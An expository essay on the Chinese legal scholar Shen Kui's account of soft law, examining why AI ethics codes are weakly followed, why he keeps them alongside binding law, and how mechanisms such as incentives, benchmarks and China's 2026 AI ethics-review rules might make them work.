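# Shen Kui on soft law, risk tiers and precaution in AI regulation

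## Shen Kui and the legal concepts he works with

Shen Kui (沈岿) is a professor at Peking University Law School who specialises in administrative law, the law that governs what public authorities may do and how they must do it. He has long studied soft law, meaning rules that people and organisations ought to follow although the state does not penalise violations. In 2024 he applied this work to artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and professional bodies had by then published many AI ethics codes, and Shen asked why the codes had so little effect (he calls this an "effectiveness deficit") and what could give them more weight alongside binding law. His answer draws on a few distinctions from legal theory, most of which predate his interest in AI.

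Shen Kui took his law degrees at Peking University, finished his doctorate in 1998 and stayed on to teach. ChinaFile's profile *Shen Kui*, last updated in July 2020, also lists visiting posts at Columbia and Georgetown, a Fulbright stay at the University of Pennsylvania, eight years as vice dean of his law school and a seat on the legal counsel committee of China's drug regulator. Both that profile and Peking University Law School's page *Professor Shen Kui, Constitutional and Administrative Law* list risk governance among his research fields. His books include *The Balance Theory* (1999), *Food Safety, Risk Governance and Administrative Law* (2018) and a work on state compensation.

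### The soft-law school

Soft law entered Chinese legal writing through international law. In *略论国际经济软法与建立国际经济新秩序的斗争*, an article on international economic soft law, Li Zerui (李泽锐, 1983) described resolutions, recommendations and declarations from international bodies that had no power to legislate. These documents used wording such as "should" and "as far as possible". A state that ignored them broke no law and faced pressure, mostly from public opinion, rather than sanctions. Li also noted that such rules were often provisional and could become hard law, which is binding and which a state can enforce.

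Two decades later Luo Haocai, a Peking University professor and former vice president of the Supreme People's Court, began to apply the idea in China. Luo and Bi Honghai (罗豪才, 毕洪海, 2006), in *通过软法的治理*, surveyed the foreign literature and asked how administrative law should respond to it. Luo then wrote the school's central book with Song Gongde, a legal scholar who had earned his doctorate at Peking University. It was published in 2009 under a Chinese title that translates as "Soft Law Is Also Law". Hein's brochure for the English edition, *Soft Law Governance* (2013), defines soft law as quasi-legal instruments with no legally binding force, or somewhat weaker force than traditional law.

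Luo and Song criticized what they called the "state control paradigm", which treats law as whatever the state lays down and enforces. They thought it no longer fit the facts. Wang Ruixue (王瑞雪, 2020) explains in *公共治理视野下的软法工具* that government is no longer the only provider of public services, that firms and associations also take on public tasks, and that decisions depend more on consultation among them than on command from above. If much of public life relies on charters, guidelines and industry standards, a definition of law that leaves them all out will miss much of what guides conduct, so Luo and Song widened the definition.

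Shen belongs to this school and has led its professional body. The 2018 *季度简报* (quarterly bulletin) of Peking University's centre for constitutional and administrative law (宪法与行政法研究中心) reports on the soft-law society's annual meeting that December, which opened with a minute's silence for Luo. Shen gave the keynote as the society's president. He traced the origins of Luo's concept of soft law and of Luo's "balance theory", an approach to administrative law concerned with the balance between rights and power. Shen's 1999 book is about balance theory. His later articles keep the concept of soft law but dispute how the school has defined the concept's limits and explained how it works.

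An AI company in China is subject to both hard and soft law. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, are hard law. The Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which a national expert committee on AI governance issued on 25 September 2021, are soft law. Under these norms, those who manage, develop, supply and use AI should promote fairness, protect privacy and keep systems controllable, among other things, but the norms carry no penalty of their own. Official bodies issued both documents, so who issued a rule does not determine whether it is hard or soft law.

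### Validity and actual effect

Shen (沈岿, 2024) opens *论软法的实施机制*, his article on how soft law is implemented, by separating two terms in Chinese legal theory that tend to be conflated in English. Validity (效力) is the normative quality that makes a rule one people ought to follow, and actual effect (实效) is the degree to which they in fact follow it. On his account, a rule can be valid but have little actual effect.

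The difference is easy to overlook in hard law, because enforcement keeps bringing conduct closer to the rule. Soft law has no such enforcement. Shen argues that its validity lies in its power to persuade, and he sets two conditions. The rule must not conflict with hard law or with hard law's principles and spirit. It must also broadly fit what society, within some range, understands and expects of a better "public good". A rule that meets both conditions has a validity of its own, though how strongly it persuades depends on the authority of whoever made it, how far people accept the good it aims at, and how much consultation went into it. Shen cites his 2022 article on the validity and persuasiveness of soft law for this account.

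Nearly all published AI ethics codes would pass this test, because hardly any contradicts a statute and hardly anyone is against fairness or privacy in general. The second condition also leaves open whose view of the public good counts. A company's code might match what its engineers expect but fall well short of what the people in its training data would want. Shen's phrase "within some range" allows for this difference but doesn't resolve it. The test therefore probably does little to filter AI codes. Its main use is to explain how a rule without sanctions can still have a claim on anyone.

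Within the Chinese debate, Zhang Yan (張龑) offers a rival diagnosis in *軟法與常態化的國家治理*, arguing that the usual definitions of soft law confuse a norm's validity with its binding force, and regularity with coercion. Zhang takes the core of soft law to be regularity, meaning what people normally do while older norms give way to newer ones. Shen's wording is arguably open to the first criticism, since he locates validity in a "persuasive binding force". But he separates validity from compliance, and his argument about AI depends more on that separation than on the word "binding".

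Shen admits that the separation also creates a difficulty. The ordinary concept of soft law already presupposes some effect, so a rule of conduct that nobody follows and that has none of the attributes of hard law can hardly be called soft law. A newly announced ethics code is therefore closer to a proposal that has to become soft law over time. The exception is a code that merely records what everyone already does, but Shen thinks such codes are rare because most soft law is meant to change how people behave.

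A firm that changes its practices to honour a code may spend more than a competitor that ignores it, and if nothing offsets the difference, the compliant firm risks losing its market. Shen therefore calls it too idealistic to expect a rule to come into general use because of its inner reasons. He finds support in the work of Miriam Hartlapp, a political scientist in Berlin, who studied the European Union's soft law in its member states. She concluded in 2019 that the key to implementation was whether those who had to act stood to gain, not legitimacy.

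Luo and Song had already listed six reasons why people comply with law of any kind: the habit of following the crowd, acceptance of the rule, incentives, diffuse social pressure such as public opinion, pressure from an organisation, and the use or threat of state force. Only the last is peculiar to hard law, so soft law appears to have the other five sources of compliance to draw on.

Shen keeps three of the five: incentives, social pressure and organisational pressure. He drops following the crowd because it requires that many people already comply, so it cannot explain how a new rule spreads. He also drops voluntary acceptance, which is a real motive but a weak one here. A person who willingly obeys a statute at least avoids punishment, while one who willingly obeys a soft rule gets no such benefit and may end up worse off. Shen adds that Luo and Song were reworking the definition of law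 in general. They gave few examples from soft-law practice and never asked whether their list was complete for soft law. He thinks it is not, and his own classification has six types of mechanism.

Shen's criticism of crowd-following seems right about the first adopters of a rule but less so about later ones. Once a third of an industry has adopted a practice, imitation could plausibly bring in much of the rest. But Shen is asking how a newly announced rule comes to be generally followed, and at first there is nobody to imitate.

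### Where soft law stops

Soft law can be understood as law without state sanctions. In *自治、国家强制与软法*, an article on autonomy, state coercion and soft law in the journal *Faxuejia* (法学家), Shen (2023) argues that neither of the two criteria Chinese scholars commonly use clearly identifies which rules belong to it.

One criterion for soft law is autonomy, which covers rules that a body outside the state makes for its own affairs, from club statutes to the bylaws of professional associations. The other is state coercion, under which a provision of state law also counts as soft law if it carries no sanction for disregarding it.

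Shen objects to the first criterion, autonomy, because it does not exclude state coercion. Suppose a statute empowers a professional association to discipline its members (the example is not his). The association writes its own rules and expels a member under them. Those rules are soft by the autonomy criterion. Yet they are valid because a higher legal norm authorises them, and if the expelled member goes on practising, the state will eventually step in.

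This also affects the second criterion. State coercion can be direct and visible, as with a fine, or it can go unmentioned until someone refuses to comply. A reader who looks only for a penalty clause will miss the second form and classify too many rules as soft.

He also rejects the idea that organisations have a "social coercion" of their own. Where the state holds a monopoly on legitimate violence, an organisation's power to run itself does not include a private power to compel. Here he disagrees with Luo and Song, who had listed compliance through social compulsion as one of the main ways law takes effect.

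After restating the two criteria, Shen has a clearer picture of typical soft law, and he also finds norms between soft and hard law that are neither. The most likely examples are authorised self-governing rules like those of the association, which no official enforces directly but which don't rely on persuasion alone. This makes his classification less tidy than Luo and Song's, which was supposed to leave no gap between soft and hard law.

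The boundary problem is milder for AI ethics codes, since most are plain pledges or recommendations. In 2024, Shen deliberately set aside the prior question of whether ethics is law of any sort. He followed Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and Effy Vayena, an ethicist in Switzerland, in treating AI ethics codes as one form of soft law.

### Risk and precaution

The other half of the vocabulary comes from risk regulation. A risk here is a possible harm, and its size depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Fu Weigang (傅蔚冈), in *对公共风险的政府规制*, distinguishes private risks, which come from one party's intent or carelessness, from public risks. Public risks come from activities that carry no moral fault and generally benefit society but can do great damage when they go wrong.

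Law can address harm afterwards, by making whoever caused it pay compensation, or beforehand, by deciding who may enter a business, setting standards and requiring disclosure. Fu argues that modern states have moved towards the second method for public risks, and that the aim shifts with it, from justice in the individual case to reducing total harm.

Risk-based regulation applies stricter rules to activities whose potential harm is more probable and more severe. In Chinese policy, this idea often appears as inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管). In Liu Quan's account (刘权, 2022, *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*), government should give new kinds of business time to develop and room for trial and error, and the timing and degree of its intervention should match the size of the public risk.

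The precautionary principle (风险预防原则) applies when regulators cannot yet estimate a risk with confidence. For example, a few animal studies may have linked a food additive to disease, with no settled evidence in humans. Under a weak version of the principle, the regulator may restrict the additive now, despite the lack of proof. Under a strong version, the regulator must restrict it, or the burden of proof shifts to the manufacturer, who must show that the additive is safe before selling it. The strong version can therefore keep a harmless product off the market for as long as the doubt lasts.

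Su Yu (苏宇), in *风险预防原则的结构化阐释*, analyses the principle in more detail. Every version has to address the expected harm, the uncertainty, the measures to be taken and the method of proof. Su derives four sub-principles from these elements: authority to act under uncertainty, proportionality across the whole measure, a minimax rule (choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad) and reversed proof. The first corresponds roughly to the weak version and the last to a common form of the strong one. Su also wants Chinese law to make proportionality graded or probabilistic, which would bring precaution closer to risk-based regulation than the two definitions suggest.

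Shen's own writing on risk is mostly about fields other than AI. It includes the 2018 book on food safety and the essay *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), in which he argues that China's public health and emergency laws themselves contributed to the slow reaction to COVID-19. He later wrote a longer study of the same episode, *Lessons from China's Response to COVID-19*, with the American scholar Jacques deLisle. They discuss intrusive means of monitoring and controlling citizens, and doubt that reform will come easily, partly because the regime is reluctant to adopt laws that would make the party-state more accountable. The two texts show concern about authorities acting too late and about what they do to people once they act, but neither concern amounts to a theory of how to regulate AI.

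Only the 2024 article deals with AI directly. The 2022 and 2023 articles supply its legal theory, and the work on food and epidemics is relevant by analogy at most. Even the 2024 article treats risk classification only as background. Shen observes that binding rules that classify and control different risks are multiplying, citing China's algorithm and generative AI rules and the EU AI Act, but says such rules cannot wholly replace soft law. He proposes no risk tiers of his own and does not invoke the precautionary principle, though he comes close to its subject when he gives AI soft law the task of preventing and governing uncertain future risks.

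## Why AI ethics codes are weakly followed and why Shen keeps them

Shen wants soft law to help prevent uncertain future risks from AI, but first he has to explain the "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字) of the existing codes. Organisations put considerable effort into writing them, but the resulting change in conduct is small by comparison. Shen doesn't quantify the effort or the change. He relies mainly on earlier research into what the codes contain, whether anyone enforces them and whether reading them changes people's decisions.

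### The evidence for a deficit

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents with principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The researchers sorted the contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, privacy in 47 and solidarity in only 6. No principle appeared in all 84. Documents that shared a principle often differed on what it required. Under transparency, for example, some called for developers to disclose source code, and others called for them to disclose how they used data, or just that they were using AI.

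These results concern agreement between codes. Jobin and colleagues didn't check whether anyone complied with the codes, and they included only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so they missed any that existed only in Chinese.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich, kept an inventory of AI ethics guidelines. Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, reported that ten of its more than 160 guidelines had practical enforcement mechanisms. They added that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement the IEEE's guidelines, although many of their engineers belonged to the IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers. The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) eventually held 173 guidelines, still with few enforcement mechanisms, before AlgorithmWatch stopped maintaining it.

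Ten out of 160 is about 6%, but the share depends heavily on what counts as a mechanism. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant reports on 634 AI soft-law programmes that he and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined. About a third had a public mechanism for making sure the programme delivered on its promise. Marchant's criterion was probably looser than AlgorithmWatch's. Either way, most codes lack enforcement, though this doesn't show how many people follow them.

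The third study came closer to measuring behaviour. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave eleven short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. In one, the participant could copy company data to a personal drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office. The researchers showed about half of the participants, chosen at random, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals.

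Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, took this to mean that the effectiveness of such codes is "almost zero". Shen thinks that goes too far, although he too treats the experiment as confirming the deficit. There are good reasons for caution. McNamara and colleagues told the control group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the fictional company's culture, so they compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. In some scenarios, the code also had little room to improve decisions. In one, 32 of the 34 students in the control group chose to stay late rather than copy the data. The researchers note that a larger sample might show an effect and that they measured intentions rather than acts. They also cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found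 no significant effect.

The ACM code also covers computing in general, and having one developer read it once can't show what happens when a whole company adopts AI principles, trains its staff in them and reports on them every year.

Some evidence from China partly fills the gap that the Western surveys leave. In *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (曾雄, 梁正, 张辉, 2024) note that Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba had all set up ethics committees, but say they could find no published review cases or transparency reports from any of them. They add that China's internet industry association had issued dozens of pacts and public appeals, but companies gave very little feedback that these were of any practical use. The committees may have done work they never published.

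Together, these studies are good evidence that most codes are vague, inconsistent with one another and unenforced. It is reasonable to infer that companies mostly fail to follow their codes, but no study in Shen's evidence tracks a sample of companies to check.

### Seven causes

Shen gives seven causes for the deficit, beginning with the lack of enforcement. The AI Now Institute, an independent research organisation, pointed out in 2017 that ethics codes assume that companies will adopt them voluntarily, and Shen calls this assumption their Achilles heel.

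The codes are also vague. Hagendorff compared 22 major guidelines and complained that they nearly always speak of "AI" as if it were one thing, when the word covers a huge range of techniques. A developer who has to choose a training dataset learns little from a sentence in favour of fairness. One result from McNamara and colleagues suggests that concrete cases might do better. Nineteen students recognised a scenario as the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid diesel cars' real emissions from inspectors. None of the nineteen would have written such software, and students who didn't mention the scandal were significantly more willing to. (The researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, so those students may have differed in other ways too.)

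AI ethics codes are also weakly followed because there are too many of them, from too many kinds of issuer, and they overlap. Shen uses the findings of Jobin and colleagues to make this point. If two codes both demand transparency but mean different things by it, a company that wants to comply must first work out which one to satisfy.

The fourth cause is a weak motive to comply. Shen thinks ethical concern about AI is widespread and sincere, but so much money is at stake that people usually set it aside. Skipping the ethical questions is also easiest in a business where speed matters most, and this adds to the cost disadvantage of firms that comply.

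Shen calls the fifth cause a compliance paradox. Researchers have developed methods that protect privacy when AI systems learn from personal data. But AI progressed rapidly because platforms, phone apps and sensors had already collected enormous amounts of it, often invasively. A company can therefore break a principle while it grows and follow it afterwards. Shen admits that nobody has enough data to say how common this is, though he thinks it very likely happens. The paradox seems to explain the lower value of late compliance more than it explains why companies ignore codes in the first place.

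Shen follows Hagendorff in explaining the sixth cause with Niklas Luhmann's sociological theory. In this theory, modern society consists of separate systems, such as business and science, and each decides by its own standards. Outside influence on a system is limited, so an ethical objection will have little force in a business until it also affects profit or reputation. Shen also borrows Ulrich Beck's image of ethics as a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. But Hagendorff warns against generalising from Luhmann's theory, because employees sometimes make a company depart from its commercial aims.

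The last cause is a belief that AI's advance is inevitable. Shen argues that most ethics guidelines describe AI as a historic force that will bring great benefits whatever anyone does, so people can only adapt to it and manage the consequences. He finds this attitude in the Montreal Declaration of 2018 and in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. A code based on this belief offers little basis for telling anyone to stop.

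Shen calls this belief the root cause of the deficit, although he earlier called the lack of enforcement the generally recognised root cause. The two claims may be compatible, since governments that think AI is inevitable and beneficial have little reason to enforce a code with sanctions. But he doesn't explain how his seven causes fit together, and some of them overlap. For instance, the weak motive and the theory of social systems are both largely about the pursuit of profit.

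Shen also leaves out of his seven causes an explanation that Hagendorff gives near the start of his paper, that some companies may like ethics codes because the codes are weak. Companies can use a code to suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and no new law is needed. Shen knows this suspicion and mentions window-dressing elsewhere in the article, but his seven causes mostly concern codes that were meant to work. If a company does prefer weak codes, clearer wording and fewer overlaps won't help much.

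### Why Shen does not write the codes off

Shen first cites company reporting as evidence that the codes have some effect. Google published AI principles in 2018 and has reported every year since on how it applies them. Shen concedes that no neutral and complete assessment of these reports exists, and that employee protest, rather than the principles, probably explains why Google left Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google wrote the principles in response to the outcry over its Maven contract. Still, Shen thinks a company that reports publicly exposes itself to supervision and criticism.

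His second point is technical progress on privacy, fairness and explainability. It is unclear how much the codes contributed to this progress. Hagendorff observed that codes most often mention principles for which engineers already had, or could develop, a technical fix. So the codes may partly have followed the engineering. Hagendorff found massive underachievement on goals without such a fix, including protecting whistleblowers and addressing the hidden social and environmental costs of AI.

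Shen sees better results in "micro-ethics", meaning ethical work on narrow technical problems. His main example is datasheets for datasets, a standard form for documenting training data. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying out the form internally.

Finally, Shen says that persuasion takes time. Hardly any AI ethics codes existed in 2016, and their spread since then shows a growing consensus that developers have ethical responsibilities. Corporate social responsibility took decades to lose some of its reputation as whitewash, and the same may happen with AI codes. Shen calls this spread a "promotion effect" and distinguishes it from implementation. That distinction is fair, but it makes this last point a hope rather than evidence of compliance.

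### Five reasons for keeping soft law

Shen gives five reasons why binding law alone isn't enough to regulate AI. If it were, even ethics codes that have some effect might be worth abandoning.

The first is speed. Technology often changes faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Shen traces this concern to a 1986 remark by the US Office of Technology Assessment and, following Marchant, divides the problem in two: many laws rest on a static view of society and technology, and legislatures, regulators and courts are becoming slower to adapt. Companies and associations can write or revise a code without going through these institutions. Marchant gives nanotechnology as an example of the delay. Some people in discussions he took part in insisted that only hard law could govern it, but fifteen years later the United States still had no law specific to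 the field.

Fast drafting is an advantage, but preventing harm depends on how soon people change what they do. Shen has just argued that persuasion takes time, possibly decades. A code written in a month does not keep pace with AI if it takes ten years to work. Some soft law is also slow to write. Technical standards, which are one form of it, can take years to develop, according to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, a paper that favours soft law for most uses of AI. Binding rules can sometimes be quick. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and China's interim measures on generative AI were in force less than nine months later. The pacing problem probably applies more to acts of the US Congress than to rules from Chinese ministries.

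Shen's second reason is that AI is too varied for uniform rules. In Arkansas, an algorithm sharply cut the care that some people with diabetes or cerebral palsy received. YouTube's recommendation system, designed to maximise viewing time, helped to spread sensational false videos. Facial recognition worked poorly on darker skin, but when Microsoft set out to improve it, critics replied that better recognition could make things worse for Black communities, which have long been targets of surveillance. A single binding rule could easily fit some of these problems badly, because they call for different remedies and people disagree about what would remedy the last one.

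He adds that regulation can work against the market and burden small businesses by creating barriers that only large companies can overcome. This is plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of a legal department over far more sales, but Shen gives no figures for AI. Soft law can also disadvantage small firms. Zeng and colleagues describe Chinese standards bodies that settle drafts within professional circles before asking for public comment, which keeps smaller companies from participating fully. They also warn that established firms may use a standard to keep new competitors out. Shen's third cause, the confusion of overlapping codes, is presumably also worst for firms with few staff to read them.

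The Brookings paper takes a middle position. Binding rules suit products such as self-driving cars, where failures can kill people and development takes about as long as rulemaking. They suit fast-changing software, such as tools against online disinformation, less well. On this view, the choice between hard and soft law depends on the application, and Shen's argument is a much stronger objection to one uniform statute than to hard law in general.

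Shen's third reason for keeping the codes is that they allow cooperation and experiment. Since nobody yet knows which detailed rule suits which system, Shen sees some value in having many codes, so that developers, lawyers and regulators can try different ones and learn from each other. The IEEE's initiative, for example, identified 120 key issues and offered companies recommendations to choose from. Shen says hard law cannot achieve this, but that seems too strong, because a regulator can also allow trials under binding rules.

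His fourth reason is that soft law creates social pressure. An organisation that rejects a code expressing a broad consensus loses standing, and if that loss outweighs the gain from ignoring the code, the pressure constrains it in practice. AlgorithmWatch similarly considers pledges "not meaningless" because employees, advocacy groups and academics can hold a company to them. This pressure depends on a consensus definite enough for people to notice a breach, and the wording of most codes makes breaches hard to notice.

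The fifth reason is that ethics codes can apply across borders. A state's binding law mostly applies only within its territory, but AI products and their risks cross borders. Shen accepts that strict EU law also affects companies and legislators elsewhere (the "Brussels effect"), but only indirectly, and it does not bind a small foreign firm with no plans to enter the EU market. An ethics code could in principle apply to firms everywhere, though he admits that the codes have not yet shown this effect in practice. The consensus behind them is also not fully global. Jobin and colleagues found no document from an African or South American country outside the work of international bodies.

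### What happened to the pledges

Shen's article came out in late 2024. On 4 February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune (2025) reported. In its next annual progress report, Google (2026) said that the AI Principles still guided its work and that it had updated them the year before.

In 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. Citing a BBC investigation, Guancha (观察者网, 2026) reports in *“我为自己的工作感到羞耻”* that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used the technology. Google replied that it reviews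 such contracts through a consistent process that includes following its AI Principles.

The episode weakens Shen's argument from company reporting. Google could keep reporting under its principles after deleting the promises that would have been hardest to reconcile with military work. None of Shen's seven causes quite covers this case, in which a company rewrites its code and so never has to break it. Such a rewrite is easy because soft law is flexible, which Shen counts as its first advantage.

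Google would have had little need to remove the pledge if it had no effect, and the old wording did give critics something definite to hold against the company. But their pressure achieved less than it had over Maven. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying and failing to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori then resigned over Google's military contracts, after Google had already signed the deal.

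In February 2026, Anthropic, another leading AI developer, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a public statement against the company cited this decision, The Next Web reported that November in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Two cases are too few to show that companies generally abandon their pledges. But both companies gave up promises that could have become a heavy burden, which fits Shen's point about weak motives better than his hope that codes gain force with time.

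## How soft law can be made to work, alone and with hard law

If AI ethics codes are not persuasive enough to change what companies do, something has to make compliance cheaper or more rewarding. Shen describes six kinds of mechanism that can do this indirectly. Most change what a company gains or loses by complying, and others clarify what compliance would involve.

One example can show how the six differ. Shen cites *Ethically Aligned Design for Assistive Robotics*, in which Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Yasuhisa Hirata of Tohoku University in Japan argue that robots for tasks such as bathing, walking and monitoring raise different ethical concerns and need separate treatment. Suppose a Chinese company makes all three kinds of robot and has signed a code promising safety, dignity and privacy. The company and what happens to it below are invented for illustration and do not come from Shen.

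### Organisations and outside pressure

A code needs people to keep working on it. In Shen's organisational mechanism, governments, companies, industry alliances, independent watchdogs and research teams write codes, update them, recruit signatories and check compliance. At the robot maker, an in-house ethics team might review each robot before launch.

Shen acknowledges that this can fail. Governments also want the industry to grow, so they may not push hard. Companies may care mostly about looking good, and an in-house team depends on the employer it is meant to check. Shen notes that in 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, over a paper criticising large language models, and that several other leaders of the team then left. He has more confidence in outside watchdogs and in research teams, "whether or not" they sit inside a company. But Gebru was running a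 research team inside a company, so her case seems to be evidence against his confidence in company research teams.

Shen's second mechanism is pressure from public opinion, protest or oversight. If a newspaper reported that the monitoring robot sent bedroom video to its maker, families might buy another brand. Shen says this works only if the media can report openly, consumers care about ethics, and the market offers them a compliant alternative. The last two conditions could easily go unmet for care robots, because the buyer is often a care home and the person the robot washes or watches may have no say in the purchase.

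Protest can come from employees or from anyone whose interests are at stake. In 2023, 11,500 American screenwriters struck for 148 days, partly to stop studios from replacing them with AI, and won an agreement that observers saw as a precedent for collective bargaining over AI. In 2019, thousands of Google employees objected to some outside members of the company's new AI ethics council, and Google dissolved it little more than a week after setting it up. Shen counts this as successful pressure and adds that protesters need not be right. The protest also removed a body that might have overseen Google's principles, so one of his mechanisms can undo another.

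For oversight, Shen draws on a 2015 proposal by Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach for a "governance coordinating committee". It would have looked for gaps and overlaps between governance programmes, warned of new problems, scored the programmes against their goals and brought the parties together to solve particular problems. Nobody set it up. Shen thinks that review boards inside companies, or more neutral bodies outside them, could do similar work. An outside board could learn a lot from the walking robot's record of falls, but under a voluntary code the maker could refuse to share it.

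### Incentives

Shen lists six incentives. An independent body can certify a company that follows a particular code, or a university can rate companies and name the best. Buyers can require compliance, and companies can form alliances that help each other and build public trust. Funders and journals can favour compliant research. Finally, regulators can supervise a company less closely if it has a working compliance system.

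Certificates and ratings mostly improve a company's reputation, so Shen regards purchases, especially by governments, as the most direct reward. If a city's public care homes bought only certified robots, their makers could recover what they had spent on compliance. Certification can also cover specific qualities. The IEEE's programme, which Zeng and colleagues describe, offers separate marks for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias.

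Shen says little about how incentives fail, but some risks are fairly clear. A certifier that depends on fees from robot makers has a reason to be lenient. Lighter supervision is risky for a bathing robot, because a company with excellent paperwork can still sell a machine that scalds someone. Wang Ruixue adds that missing out on an incentive can feel much like a penalty. A robot maker that can't sell to public care homes may lose most of its market, even though no official has fined it, so the incentive most likely to work is also the least voluntary in practice. Wang wants governments to weigh costs and benefits before using incentives, and to use them with restraint.

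### Technical methods and benchmarks

A company that wants to comply still has to turn "fairness" or "dignity" into engineering decisions. Gebru's team designed datasheets for datasets. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators record why they made it, what it contains, and how they collected and processed the data. The robot maker's engineers might learn from one that their walking data included hardly anyone who uses a cane. They could then collect more data before training the robot.

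ECCOLA, a method from a team led by Ville Vakkuri at the University of Vaasa in Finland, is meant to raise developers' awareness of AI ethics and make ethics a normal part of agile development. Many software teams work this way, building a product in short cycles and revising it after each one. ECCOLA is modular and meant to suit different kinds of systems engineering, and developers use it alongside their existing methods. The robot maker could discuss who may see the monitoring robot's video while engineers are designing the camera, when changes are still easy to make.

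Neither method obliges anyone to act on its findings. The evidence for them is also mostly about uptake. Shen reports that the datasheets paper went through eight versions between March 2018 and December 2021 and had 2,263 citations, and that Vakkuri's team refined ECCOLA over several years of use. This is evidence of sustained interest, but not that products became safer or fairer.

Benchmarks, Shen's fifth mechanism, apply a general principle to one use. Shen thinks Weng and Hirata's separate treatment of each type of robot serves the same purpose, though they didn't set out to write benchmarks. Rismani and Moon analysed a poll on bathing robots for the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank. The results suggested that consumers could accept autonomous bathing robots if they felt safe and in control, though a few participants worried about privacy from the robot itself. A bathing benchmark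 might therefore require a stop control within the user's reach and limit what the cameras record. A walking benchmark would deal mainly with falls, and a monitoring benchmark with consent and access to data.

Such rules are much easier to check than a promise of dignity. However, Weng and Hirata discuss six types of assistive robot. If several organisations each wrote a benchmark for every type, companies would again face the confusion of overlapping codes that Shen blames for weak compliance. Shen also says that not every soft law needs all his mechanisms. A code that is already specific can do without benchmarks, and one that isn't technical may not need technical methods.

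### Soft rules that become binding

Shen's sixth mechanism is interaction with hard law. A company that expects a voluntary rule to become compulsory has a reason to adopt it early, since redesigning a robot later may cost more. Shen borrows an idea from Andreas Zimmermann, an international lawyer at the University of Potsdam, who found that non-binding agreements between states can have a "pre-law function" because they may set out terms that the states will later accept in a treaty.

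Shen's main AI example of this hardening is wrong. He says California has written the Asilomar AI Principles into state legislation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published these 23 principles, which came out of a 2017 meeting of AI researchers and other scholars. The California Legislature's *Assembly Concurrent Resolution No. 215* (2018) only expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. It places no duty on AI companies. In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute also presented the vote as an endorsement. A committee of the California State Assembly later considered a virtually identical measure to express "continued support".

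The resolution is better understood as soft law about other soft law, though it may have made the principles more persuasive by lending them a legislature's authority.

Europe is a better example. Zeng and colleagues describe how the European Commission first issued policy and ethics documents, including the 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, and then proposed the binding AI Act in 2021. Shen points out that the Act's preamble still encourages companies and standards bodies to take the guidelines into account when writing voluntary standards.

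### China's ethics-review rules

China has gone further since Shen's article by making companies review the ethics of their own AI work. In September 2023, the science ministry and nine other bodies issued general measures on ethics review in science and technology. They covered research with human participants or laboratory animals, and other work that posed ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. A draft for AI followed in August 2025, and the government adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. Ten government departments published the trial measures in early April, and the measures took effect when issued.

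Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial translation of the rules. They require universities, research and medical institutions, companies and other organisations engaged in AI work to set up an ethics committee and make sure it can work independently. An organisation without an adequate committee must use an outside service centre. Whoever leads a project with possible ethical risks applies for review and submits information including the data sources, how the algorithm works, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. It then follows up, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end the work.

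Five of the six basic requirements in the 2021 Ethical Norms, an older soft-law document, reappear as review criteria: human well-being, fairness, privacy, controllability and responsibility. Transparency replaces the sixth, ethical literacy. The criteria are more concrete than the earlier requirements. Under fairness, for example, the committee considers whether the developers chose their training data by reasonable standards and took measures against bias. But the committee still decides what counts as "reasonable", so the ethical principles have hardened much less than the duty to hold a review.

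Three kinds of work also need a second review by experts whom the authorities organise:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions, life or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks.

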